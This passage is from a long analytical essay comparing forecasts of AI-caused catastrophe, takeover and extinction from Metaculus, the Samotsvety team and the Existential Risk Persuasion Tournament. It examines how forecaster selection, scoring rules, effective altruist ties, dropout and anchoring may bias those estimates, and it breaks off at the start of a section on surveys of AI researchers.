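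Strong selection should have produced a higher forecast, given how widely Metaculus users disagree. When about 1,300 people had answered the general extinction question, the median was 1% and the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%. The gap between the median and 8% implies a standard deviation of about 3.2 in log-odds. With that spread and the superforecasters' 0.38% as a starting point, the participation formula gives 25% if people who put the odds of catastrophe ten times higher are just under three times as likely to answer. It gives 2% if they are about one and a half times as likely. The calculation is rough because the spread comes from a question about extinction from all causes, but it suggests that any selection by worry on Metaculus is mild, or that something is hiding it.

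The mean forecast is far above the median on two Metaculus questions about AI catastrophe. After 44 people had answered *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. The lower half of the forecasts can contribute at most half a percentage point to that mean, so if all forecasts counted equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% among 70 forecasters.

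Suppose a third of forecasters say 55% and the rest say 1%. The median is 1% and the mean is 19%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is Samotsvety's method without its step of dropping the extremes, is about 5%. A large AI-concerned minority can therefore forecast on Metaculus without changing the headline figure. The different averaging methods may explain some of the gap between Metaculus and Samotsvety, but they can't explain most of it, because the geometric mean in this example is still far below 25%.

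Scoring could also lower the forecasts. If a user believes the chance of extinction is p and reports q, their expected score under a logarithmic scoring rule is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when they report their true belief (q = p). But nobody is scored after extinction, so only the second term remains, and it is highest when q is zero. A user who cares only about points therefore does best by entering the lowest number the site allows, whatever they believe.

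Probably few people do this for the points. Few of today's users will be alive in 2100 to collect them, and question series like *Ragnarök* carry no prize pool or medals, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. The more likely problem is that forecasters have little reason to try. In a comment summarised in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forecaster called Linch complains about the missing incentives and poor feedback, and mentions users who joke about betting low. Linch also thought one of their own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

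The problem also affects some questions more than others. Most users would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, and the site might well score them, so the first two *Ragnarök* questions are largely unaffected. If the rule were pushing forecasts down hard, Metaculus forecasts should be especially low on extinction compared with those from the XPT, whose organisers used a different scoring method. But Metaculus's 2% for a population below 5,000 is about five times the superforecasters' figure, while its 3.99% for catastrophe was less than twice theirs. The dates differ by three years, which weakens the comparison, but it shows no sign of a large distortion.

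Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety, gave Metaculus little weight on AI for another reason. The site rewards users for forecasting on many questions, and Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Joseph Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland's own team had published a much higher forecast than Metaculus's, but his guess is believable because entering a forecast on the site takes ten seconds.

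It is less clear that shallow forecasts are low forecasts. A user who read Carlsmith's report and simply adopted its original estimate would have answered 5% by 2070, which is higher than the community's figure but nowhere near 25%. And giving more weight to users with better records cut the site's implied probability of near-extinction from all causes by more than two-thirds. If careless users were dragging the forecast down, one would expect that weighting to raise it. (It remains possible that the users with the best records are also the ones most alert to how the points work.)

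Forecasts are much higher on one group of Metaculus questions, which ask how the existential risk from AGI depends on when it arrives. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports forecasts of 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% after that. At the time, Metaculus and Manifold forecasters gave AGI about an even chance of arriving before 2030, so those early years alone would contribute about 25 percentage points of risk, which matches Samotsvety's estimate for takeover. The wording may account for much of the difference from 2%, because "existential risk" usually covers a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. The questions may also have drawn a much more worried set of users than the others did, because they are complicated and appeal mainly to people who already think about AI risk. These two explanations can't be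 separated without a record of who answered each question.

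## Samotsvety's recruitment and its estimates without highly engaged effective altruists

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but Samotsvety's founders chose the forecasters who produced its 25% estimate. The founders may have selected for worry about AI as well as skill, perhaps unintentionally. The team's separate estimate of 14%, which excludes its highly engaged effective altruists, is a rough check on this.

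### How the team formed

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the team on INFER, a forecasting platform then known as CSET-Foretell. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* says they won the platform's team competition in 2020 and 2021. According to Samotsvety (2022), they also began inviting people with very strong records and "sensible comments", mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with a few from INFER and Metaculus. The founders added some strong forecasters through social connections, and Lifland, who wrote the 2022 announcement, acknowledged that this left the group "a bit more EA-skewed" than it would otherwise have been.

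Friendship is the most obvious way that worry about AI could have influenced recruitment, since friends tend to know each other's views and often share them. The team says the friends were also strong forecasters, so recruiting them need not have lowered the standard. The requirement for sensible comments could also favour people who agree with the founders, because most people find views they share sensible. But the team's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and a stranger's comments on those questions would usually reveal little about their views on AI catastrophe.

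At least one member, a doctoral student in machine learning, takes part mainly in AI forecasts "due to expertise". The team's website lists no score or ranking for this member. About five of the team's forecasters had some background in AI in 2022.

Samotsvety's website lists 16 members, eight of whom are superforecasters. Four of the eleven people who made the 2022 forecasts are also superforecasters, though some may have earned the title after making them. The gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters in the XPT therefore partly reflects disagreement among superforecasters.

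In a review of *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book about humanity's long-term prospects, Lifland recalled that he had expected "tons of skepticism" when the team discussed Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Instead, almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. If he had knowingly recruited people who shared his concern about AI, their estimates would not have surprised him.

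This is a good reply to the crudest version of the selection explanation, but it doesn't rule out subtler ones. Recruiting through friends can skew a group without the recruiter noticing. The members also gave these figures while discussing the report, which estimated 5%, so the figures don't show what anyone thought before reading it.

### The September 2022 estimates

Lifland collected eleven sets of forecasts, including his own, and averaged them after dropping the highest and lowest for each question. To reduce concern about "in-group bias", he also separately aggregated the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining Samotsvety. Most of the five had hardly engaged with the movement, and one was sympathetic but uninvolved.

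Samotsvety did not publish an aggregate for the other six forecasters. The table includes a rough one, calculated from the two published figures as if Lifland had averaged all eleven forecasts without dropping any.

| Question | All eleven | The five | The other six (implied) | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% | 14% | about 38% | 3–91.5% |
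| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | about 53% | 4–98% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | about 76% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | about 38% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | about 69% | 45–80% |

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The question about existential catastrophe covers any caused by AI, not just a takeover by misaligned systems, and Lifland thought the other ways AI could cause one mattered. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

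For both takeover and existential catastrophe, the highly engaged effective altruists gave odds about 3.7 times as high as the other five members did. This difference is substantial, but far too small for ties to effective altruism alone to explain the team's 25%. If the other five had given the superforecasters' 0.38%, the six highly engaged members would have needed to give odds about 3,600 times as high to bring the average up to 25%.

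The five were slightly more confident than the rest of the team that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. Dividing each group's takeover estimate by its estimate for transformative AI gives the chance of takeover if such AI arrives: 31% for the whole team and 16% for the five. These figures are rough because the two questions have slightly different conditions. The disagreement is therefore about how dangerous transformative AI would be.

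A common criticism of the team is that its members were, as 80,000 Hours puts it, "selected for interest in AI". This is plausible, and interest may help explain why they expect AGI earlier than other forecasters do. But people can be interested in AI without being worried about it, as on Metaculus. The five shared the team's high expectations for AI this century and still gave takeover about half the odds that the full team did.

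### How much of the gap the split removes

If the five answered as the whole team would have without its ties to effective altruism, removing those ties would lower the team's estimate from 25% to 14%. That drop would close 11 of the 24.6 percentage points between the team's estimate and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, or about 45% of the gap. In log-odds, it would close only about 16%.

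The two scales give different results because the same proportional change in odds spans more percentage points near the middle of the range than near zero. Going from 25% to 14% roughly halves the odds, and going from 14% to 0.38% divides them by another 43. Doubling the superforecasters' odds would raise their forecast only from 0.38% to about 0.8%, closing less than 2% of the gap in percentage points. On that scale, a twofold change in odds therefore appears to explain nearly half of the gap or almost none of it, depending on which end one starts from, while in log-odds it explains the same share from either end.

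Log-odds also fit the way evidence works, because by Bayes' rule a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor that doesn't depend on where the person started. Someone at 0.38% would need a great deal of evidence to reach 14%, and comparatively little more to reach 25%. The 16% figure is therefore more informative for working out why two groups disagree. Percentage points are better for some practical purposes. A funder who cares about the expected number of deaths, which is proportional to the probability, could reasonably say that the split removes 45% of what matters.

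It also depends on how comparable the figures are. The XPT had no question about takeover, so every available XPT figure is for a different outcome.

| XPT forecast compared with Samotsvety's 25% | Share of gap removed, percentage points | Share of gap removed, log-odds | Remaining ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction: 0.38% | 45% | 16% | 43 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe: 2.13% | 48% | 26% | 7.5 |
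| AI experts, extinction: 3% | 50% | 30% | 5.3 |
| AI experts, catastrophe: 12% | 85% | 80% | 1.2 |

Takeover is arguably closer to catastrophe than to extinction, though a takeover might kill less than a tenth of humanity. If it is compared with catastrophe, excluding the highly engaged effective altruists removes about 26% of the gap with the superforecasters. The remaining five forecasters' estimate of 14% is also very close to the 12% given by the XPT's AI experts. This is some evidence that the five's estimate is not eccentric, unless the experts were also selected for being worried about AI.

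The takeover estimates can also be roughly converted into extinction estimates. If half of all takeovers led to extinction by 2100, the team's 25% would become 12.5% and the five's 14% would become 7%. Using the five's estimate instead of the team's would then remove about 18% of the log-odds gap with the superforecasters' 0.38%. If only one takeover in ten led to extinction, the switch would remove about 31% of the remaining gap, because the difference between takeover and extinction would already account for much of the original one.

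The estimates for existential catastrophe allow a better-matched comparison. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc. for its superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make some additional forecasts about AGI. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070. On the same condition, Samotsvety's figures were 38% for everyone and 23% for the five, so counting only the five removes about 32% of the gap with the superforecasters, measured in log-odds. The questions still differ a little, because Samotsvety's included disasters in which humans misuse AI. The superforecasters also made their last updates in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

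Across these comparisons with superforecasters, dropping the highly engaged effective altruists removes roughly a sixth to a third of the disagreement in log-odds. That share doesn't measure how much of the disagreement comes from selection, because the five remaining forecasters are a poor stand-in for outsiders.

### Whether the five can stand in for outsiders

Five people is a very small sample, but later figures support the standard deviation of about 1.8 in log-odds that the team's 2022 range suggested. Samotsvety (2024) published individual forecasts for the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten. The six members who answered gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which have a standard deviation of 1.7 in log-odds.

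With a standard deviation of 1.8, randomly dividing eleven people into groups of five and six would produce a difference at least as large as the real one about a quarter of the time. The ties to effective altruism might therefore have made no difference to the forecasts, or a much bigger difference than the published figures suggest. The range within one standard error of the five's average runs from about 7% to 27%, and at the lower end the split would remove about a third of the gap with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Lifland's description of the method seems to imply that he also dropped the highest and lowest forecasts among the five, in which case the 14% rests on three people. The similar result for existential catastrophe adds little evidence, since the same five people were answering a closely related question.

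Lifland sorted members by their involvement in effective altruism *before* joining, which is the right choice for studying recruitment. But several of the five had become more involved by the time they made their forecasts. If their teammates had made them more worried, 14% would be higher than the estimate they would have given as newcomers.

The five had also joined through the same founders as everyone else. Someone can worry about AI without being connected to effective altruism, so removing highly engaged members does not remove selection on belief. If, as before, log-odds in the wider population have a mean corresponding to the superforecasters' 0.38% and a standard deviation of 2, someone who gives ten times the odds another person does would have to be about 13 times as likely to join for the team to reach 25%, and about 9 times as likely for the five to reach 14%. If the mean instead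 corresponds to the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe, the figure for the five falls to about 3.

A factor of 9 seems too high, because the founders found these people mainly through their records on other questions. A factor of 3 is easier to believe, particularly if worried forecasters were more eager to accept an invitation from founders interested in AI. Selection could therefore explain some of what is left after the split too, but it would have to be surprisingly strong to explain all of it.

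Members also decided whether to take part in each exercise. When the team updated its AGI timelines in January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) warned that forecasters who found AI important or interesting "could have self-selected into the discussion", and added that nearly the same people had taken part the year before. If all 16 people now on the website were members in September 2022, eleven answered and five did not. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.8 and the worst case, in which those five were the least worried, the whole team's average would have been about 9%. That is well below 25%, but its odds are still about 26 times those of a 0.38% forecast. The true effect is probably smaller, because a team of fewer than 16 would have had fewer members who did not answer.

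All eleven members also shared the same discussions, going through Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Most had read the report, or at least skimmed it or watched a presentation. Selection can affect which arguments get written as well as who makes the forecasts. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy is unlikely to spend a year writing a long report about it, so an open-minded reader will find more, and more careful, arguments for the risk than against it. Samotsvety listed this selection of arguments among the things its members had been thinking about since their earlier forecasts. Sorting the members by affiliation can't detect its effect, because both groups did the same reading and attended the same meetings.

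Shared discussion did not produce agreement, however. The 2024 forecasts differ by a factor of 40, and one forecaster reported swinging between 0.2% and 20%. Members who give AI a 1% or 2% chance of killing a million people in a year are evidently welcome in the team. If pressure to conform were strong, one would expect a narrower spread after years of talking to one another. (A wide spread is compatible with milder pressure that moves everyone up a little.)

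The split could also exaggerate the effect of ties to effective altruism, if the six knew more about AI risk when they joined. These biases push in opposite directions, and there is no good way to work out their net effect. Settling the matter would require the forecasts the five would have given on the day they were invited, which nobody seems to have recorded.

### Which forecasts people request and cite

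Even a perfectly representative team can contribute to a biased picture if people only hear from teams with high estimates. Samotsvety's takeover estimate exists because someone asked for it. Lifland mentioned in his book review that the team was much less sceptical about AI risk than he had expected, and Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, asked him in a comment for its figures on takeover and AI timelines. If the team had read Carlsmith's report and been unconcerned, Lifland would have had less to mention and Wildeford less reason to ask, and a low estimate might never have been published.

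The other three questions came from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major funder of effective altruist projects. Two weeks after Samotsvety published its estimates, the foundation's Future Fund announced a prize competition on the same three questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the announcement, gave his own probabilities, and all three were lower than Samotsvety's. This doesn't fit very well with the idea that a worried funder was asking worried forecasters to confirm its views.

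| Question | Beckstead | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 15% (loss of control only) | 38% (any AI cause) |
| AGI within about 20 years | 20% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 73% |

The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 15% estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. Superforecasters chosen by Good Judgment would review some entries separately and could recommend awards that the fund had refused. Beckstead thought it "really possible" that the concern about AI was "a misguided sideshow". FTX went bankrupt before the competition closed, and he later wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Still, a funder looking only for alarming numbers would be unlikely to offer up to $1.5 million for an analysis that lowered the estimate.

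The Future Fund also initiated the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report, and Open Philanthropy took over the review after FTX collapsed. So funders with ties to effective altruism paid for some of the best-known low estimates of AI risk, and those estimates were published. These funders seem to have influenced the literature mostly by deciding that AI catastrophe is worth forecasting. I can find no sign in these cases that they wanted a particular answer.

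Citation can also favor forecasters whom the reviewers know. The January 2023 timelines update began when Epoch AI, a research group whose staff the team called "our colleagues", asked for new figures to include in a literature review. Epoch AI then rated the team's forecast the best of those based on judgement. The forecast may well deserve that rating, and it concerns when AGI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. But a team that Epoch's staff didn't know would have been less likely to get the request and appear in the review.

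Lifland's advice on whose forecasts to trust is reasonable but can favour high estimates. He gave most weight to people with great judgement who had spent "a ton of time" on forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher. He ranked Samotsvety next and superforecasters third, and admitted he was biased about the order of those two. Few people devote years to a risk they consider negligible, so anyone who follows this advice will hear mainly from people who take the risk seriously.

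Most of Samotsvety's publicity has little to do with its views on AI risk. Of the 15 items listed in its *Media mentions*, four are about the risk of nuclear war, two are about forecasting the progress of AI, and several others praise the team's record. Journalists and bloggers seem to have found Samotsvety because it won competitions, which makes it harder to argue that the team is well known only because its AI estimates are high.

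The same can't be said with confidence of high-estimate forecasters as a group. One commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the XPT noted that Scott Alexander had singled out Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Wildeford for strong results in his forecasting competitions, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This may suggest that the best forecasters are more worried, but the commenter added that the sample was tiny and "very confounded by community effects", by which forecasters Alexander happened to notice, and by the commenter's own tendency to notice examples that agreed with them.

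Alexander's readers include many effective altruists, so forecasters with ties to the movement are more likely to enter his competitions and to be familiar to him when they do well. An equally accurate forecaster who has no such ties and thinks AI risk is negligible may never enter, or may win without anyone on the forum remarking on it. Another commenter objected to the idea that forecasters think the risk is low, because they knew "a bunch of excellent forecasters" with much higher estimates. Someone jokingly replied that perhaps this commenter's sampling techniques were better than Tetlock's. The reply has a point, since acquaintances are a convenience sample. It would be fairer to take the top names from a leaderboard before anyone had looked at their views on AI, and to count those who declined to answer.

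## Who joined the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters in the XPT had earned their title on other questions before anyone asked them about AI, which makes them a better comparison group than a forecaster's acquaintances. But some declined to join. The experts were more obviously selected, because they qualified through their work on the risks they would forecast. Selection in either group could have widened or narrowed the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3%.

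### Recruitment

To find experts, the organisers contacted existential risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the organisers also asked their professional contacts to pass on the invitation. An open call on the Effective Altruism Forum sought people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. The call included an endorsement from William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who called taking part "a very high-impact activity". His endorsement would carry much more weight with an effective altruist than with a machine learning professor who had never heard of him.

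The advertised pay was $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Karger estimated the work at about 50 hours, so the minimum was about $40 an hour. Many AI researchers can earn far more than that, so those who applied probably had some other reason for applying. Applicants also learned from the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete on how persuasive their reasons were. A persuasion contest may appeal most to people who already have a view they want to spread.

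About 500 people applied, and 80 got places as experts. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They chose 32 AI experts, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 experts each on biological and nuclear risks, and 9 on climate. AI had the most experts because it had the most questions.

The analysts were judging people's expertise rather than their opinions. But years of work at an existential risk organisation count as expertise, and few people take such a job if they think the risks are negligible. Karger described the experts as "in many ways a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project, and did not claim that they represented experts in general.

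The organisers asked applicants to the open call about their views on existential risk before choosing anyone. If those answers still exist, someone could check whether the accepted applicants were more worried than the rejected ones. This would measure the effect of the screening, but not whether worried people were more likely to apply.

The organisers recruited superforecasters separately. They approached many of them personally and posted on the forum where superforecasters discuss which projects to join.

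Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's later pages give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while some posts from 2023 reverse the two numbers. The later version must be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI risk questions. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the XPT paper, quotes the journal version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed all four stages. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, 19% and 51% dropped out, which matches the rates a commenter gives under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

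### Effective altruists among the participants

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the full report that a commenter quotes under the announcement. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

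If meetup attendance were the only reason the AI experts' median was 3% rather than 0.38%, attendees' odds for extinction from AI would have to be about 570 times as high as other people's. The two medians differ by 2.09 in log-odds, and the share of attendees was 33 percentage points higher among the experts, so attendees' log-odds would have to be 2.09 ÷ 0.33 = 6.3 higher. The average attendee would then give extinction from AI a probability of about 55%, and the average non-attendee about 0.2%.

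Almost nobody believes that attending a meetup goes with so large a difference, so attendance alone can't explain the gap. Hours worked on existential risk also differ by 33 points, so they would need the same ratio to explain it. The calculation treats the published medians as averages of log-odds and assumes that AI experts had attended meetups as often as the other experts. If either assumption is wrong, the conclusion might change.

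Using medians properly doesn't make the explanation much more plausible. Suppose non-attendees' log-odds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Even if every attendee answered 99%, a group with 42% attendees would have a median of only about 2.6%, because most of its members would be non-attendees. With a standard deviation of 3, the median could reach the experts' 3%, but attendees' odds would again have to be nearly 600 times as high as non-attendees'.

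The share of attendees among the AI experts matters much more. If 42% of the 80 experts had attended, that would be about 34 people. If those 34 were all 15 general risk experts and 19 AI experts, then 59% of the AI experts had attended. The table also includes the extreme case in which every AI expert had attended.

| Share of AI experts who had attended a meetup | Ratio of odds needed for the extinction gap | Implied extinction forecasts, attendees and others | Ratio of odds needed for the catastrophe gap |
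|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 570 | 55% and 0.2% | 260 |
| 59% | 66 | 15% and 0.3% | 39 |
| 100% | 10 | 3% and 0.3% | 7.5 |

A tenfold difference is believable only in the extreme case. Samotsvety's highly engaged effective altruists gave odds about 3.7 times as high as their teammates did. If the same ratio held between attendees and non-attendees in the XPT, attendance would explain about a fifth of the extinction gap in log-odds at 42% attendance, and a little under a third at 59%. The ratio comes from only eleven people, so it could easily be wrong. It may also be too high for the XPT, because going to one meetup is a much weaker tie than being highly engaged.

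The test measures ties to effective altruism, and selection by worry could be stronger. Under the assumptions used earlier for the participation formula, selection could produce the experts' 3% if someone who gives ten times the odds another person does were only about 3.3 times as likely to end up in the group. That is plausible, because people first chose a field, then chose to apply, and then had to beat five other applicants for a place. The meetup figures therefore rule out a simple explanation based on ties to effective altruism, but they don't rule out selection by belief.

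Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This could be because they mostly talked to people who shared their worry, or because people tend to assume that others agree with them.

The forecasts about nuclear war are more informative. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement gives the nuclear experts' median for extinction by 2100 as 0.55%, against 0.074% for superforecasters. The experts' odds were about 7.5 times as high, close to the ratio of 8 for AI. Yet effective altruists tend to think nuclear war is much less likely than AI to end humanity. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is influential in the movement, put existential risk over the next century at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. If ties to effective altruism drove the experts' forecasts, the gap between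 experts and superforecasters should be much bigger for AI than for nuclear war.

The similar gaps suggest that specialists in a danger tend to rate it higher than outsiders do, whether or not effective altruists share their concern. Selection could still explain this, because people who think nuclear war could end humanity are more likely to study it, but so could the specialists' greater knowledge. There were only 12 nuclear experts, so the close match between the ratios is partly luck.

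The experts didn't give high numbers for every risk. Karger says both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Scientists have reasonable estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which leaves less room for people's outlook to affect their answers.

### Refusals and dropouts

Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. They preferred to spend the time on other things, such as crosswords. If other sceptics stayed out for the same reason, the superforecasters who joined were more worried than superforecasters in general. A representative group would then have given a figure below 0.38%, even further from the experts' figure.

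Three people could not have changed the median much. If the superforecasters' log-odds had a standard deviation of 2, adding three forecasts near zero would have lowered the median from 0.38% to about 0.35%. Halving it would take about 24 such forecasts. There may have been many more than three such people, since most people who ignore an invitation don't explain why, but estimating the effect requires a count of everyone the organisers approached.

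Karger also suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy to join. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone could reasonably prefer to spend 50 hours trying to prevent it. In that case, the experts' 3% would be too low. He was less concerned about this because the experts' answers were similar to those in earlier studies of expert opinion. That similarity is only modestly reassuring, because most of those studies also relied on people who chose to answer and could have missed the same busy people.

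A commenter under the announcement argued for the opposite bias, that the experts who joined may be unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. The commenter reasoned that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but odd for a professor, and took the experts' higher dropout rate as a sign that many of them had second thoughts about joining.

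The argument is plausible, though busy experts could also drop out for more ordinary reasons. The commenter proposed a good test, which is to recruit academics and doctoral students in unrelated fields. They would have about as little free time as the experts and would find the tournament just as odd, but they would not have chosen a career in existential risk. If they also gave high forecasts, willingness to join would seem to matter more than choice of field.

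Some of those who left were sceptics. One participant, who had found the tournament through Scott Alexander's blog, said they put a lot of thought into the first round but soon lost interest. They found it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for dozens of questions, and felt pushed by the questions towards taking extinction seriously. Another participant, who didn't describe their views on the risks, blamed the workload. One forecast about pandemics took them about 90 minutes. Teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the details.

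Karger called the dropout a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the overall forecasts, because everyone made independent forecasts at the start and those who stayed changed theirs little. The number of AI experts included in the 3% median supports him. It covers 29 of the 32, although only about half of all the experts finished, so it almost certainly includes people who left early. Even if the three missing experts had all given forecasts near zero, the median would have been about 2.3%, again assuming a standard deviation of 2.

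Dropout could still have made the AI experts' final median of 3% slightly too high. The median fell from 6% during the tournament, and anyone who left early kept an early forecast, which they might have lowered had they stayed. Karger thought that the people who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much.

Outside reviewers had similar concerns. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released two of the XPT report: *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and a companion by a second evaluator. *Deep Analysis* quotes questions from the summary of these evaluations, including whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether the organisers had adequately considered bias from dropout. These are questions rather than findings of bias. *Deep Analysis* also reports that the organisers published no written response, and that the journal version describes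 the choice of experts in the same way and adds no formal analysis of dropout.

### Doubts about the superforecasters

Several participants thought the superforecasters in the XPT were not very good. One said the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster when they were "really not", and that a member of their group had insisted humanity could end only if God decided to end it. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. Somebody gave a number below 100 when asked how many humans will ever live in the future. A third participant concluded that the selection of superforecasters "had not been very strict".

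The complaints don't show that many of the superforecasters were ordinary internet users. If they were, their low median would deserve less weight. Karger says the superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research and that the organisers looked for them where such people could be found. The participant who denied being a superforecaster was guessing how the organisers had classified them. From the third stage on, superforecasters and experts worked in the same teams, so some of the bad answers may have come from experts.

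Amateurs are more likely to have got in through the open call. The participant who came through Alexander's blog got a place despite being, by their own account, neither an academic nor a superforecaster. If the organisers counted such people at all, they probably counted them as experts, in which case the objection would also apply to the experts' median.

Even if a fairly large number of people were wrongly labeled as superforecasters, it would make little difference to the gap. If ten of the 88 didn't deserve the title and gave the ten lowest forecasts, removing them would raise the median from 0.38% to about 0.5%, assuming a standard deviation of 2. Raising it to the experts' 3% would require removing the 62 lowest forecasts, so the label would have to be wrong for most of the group, and almost entirely among people who saw little risk.

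Karger didn't deny that some participants made little effort. He read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others sounded like "two 10-year-olds arguing". He saw good and bad contributions from both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups' later accuracy was about equal.

### The reference estimates

The organisers gave participants background material for each question. For AI risk, it included seven earlier estimates from individual forecasters and surveys of experts. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, a range from zero to 10%, and 0.05%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that the experts had anchored on these figures, keeping their own forecasts too close to them. The commenter thought superforecasters were better at resisting this and would have noticed that most of the estimates came from effective altruists,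 who might share a bias.

If this is right, selection could have raised the experts' forecasts even if the experts had been representative. Published probabilities of disaster come disproportionately from worried people, so anyone who anchors on a list of them will give a somewhat higher forecast.

Some anecdotes support this. Karger recalls an expert who based their forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Another participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied the structure of Joseph Carlsmith's estimate and put in their own numbers. That participant also had a simpler explanation for why the experts' forecasts resembled the earlier ones, which was that similar people had made both.

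Anchoring would have to be very strong to explain the gap. Superforecasters saw the same list and still ended at 0.38%. If the experts would have agreed with them without seeing any estimates, then to reach 3% they would have had to move about 80% of the way, in log-odds, from the superforecasters' view to the 5% on the list. The experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe is even harder to explain by anchoring, because it is higher than every estimate on the list. That comparison isn't exact, since most of the listed estimates were for outcomes worse than the death of a tenth of humanity. The nuclear experts' 0.55% was also more than five times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

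The list could even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who gave extinction from AI a probability of 22%, thought that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to sound crazier than that. If so, the list brought high and low forecasts closer together, and the two groups might have differed more without it.

Anchoring affects the public's answers to these questions. The institute asked several hundred people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. So people who weren't recruited for their interest in existential risk can give forecasts nearly as high as the experts'. When the institute asked the same people again and showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger says that when the institute took the least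 likely events off the list in later work, several people chose the lowest probability that was left.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement wondered whether the experts' high forecasts were also a product of anchoring. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the team, but that anchoring probably mattered less in the tournament. The employee reasoned that most of the experts had already formed a view of the risks and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The exchange was about how the question asked for a probability rather than about the list of earlier estimates, but the same reply would apply to both.

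The reply is reasonable, but it makes selection more important, because if most experts arrived with settled views, their forecasts depend heavily on which experts came. The commenter answered that even an effect much weaker than the one on the public could change the forecasts a great deal, since the public's forecasts had fallen by several orders of magnitude. Karger said that as of September 2024 the institute had not tried the list of unlikely events on experts or superforecasters.

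## Estimates from panels and surveys with planned sampling

If the XPT's expert forecasts were high because worried people were more eager to apply, experts invited from a defined list should give lower forecasts.

### Published AI researchers

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size.

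The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. It also linked to earlier surveys in the series, so a researcher who looked at them could have found out that there would be questions about extinction. Unlike Metaculus users, respondents couldn't pick their questions. Each got one of three questions about extinction at random, and nearly everyone answered another question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

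| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
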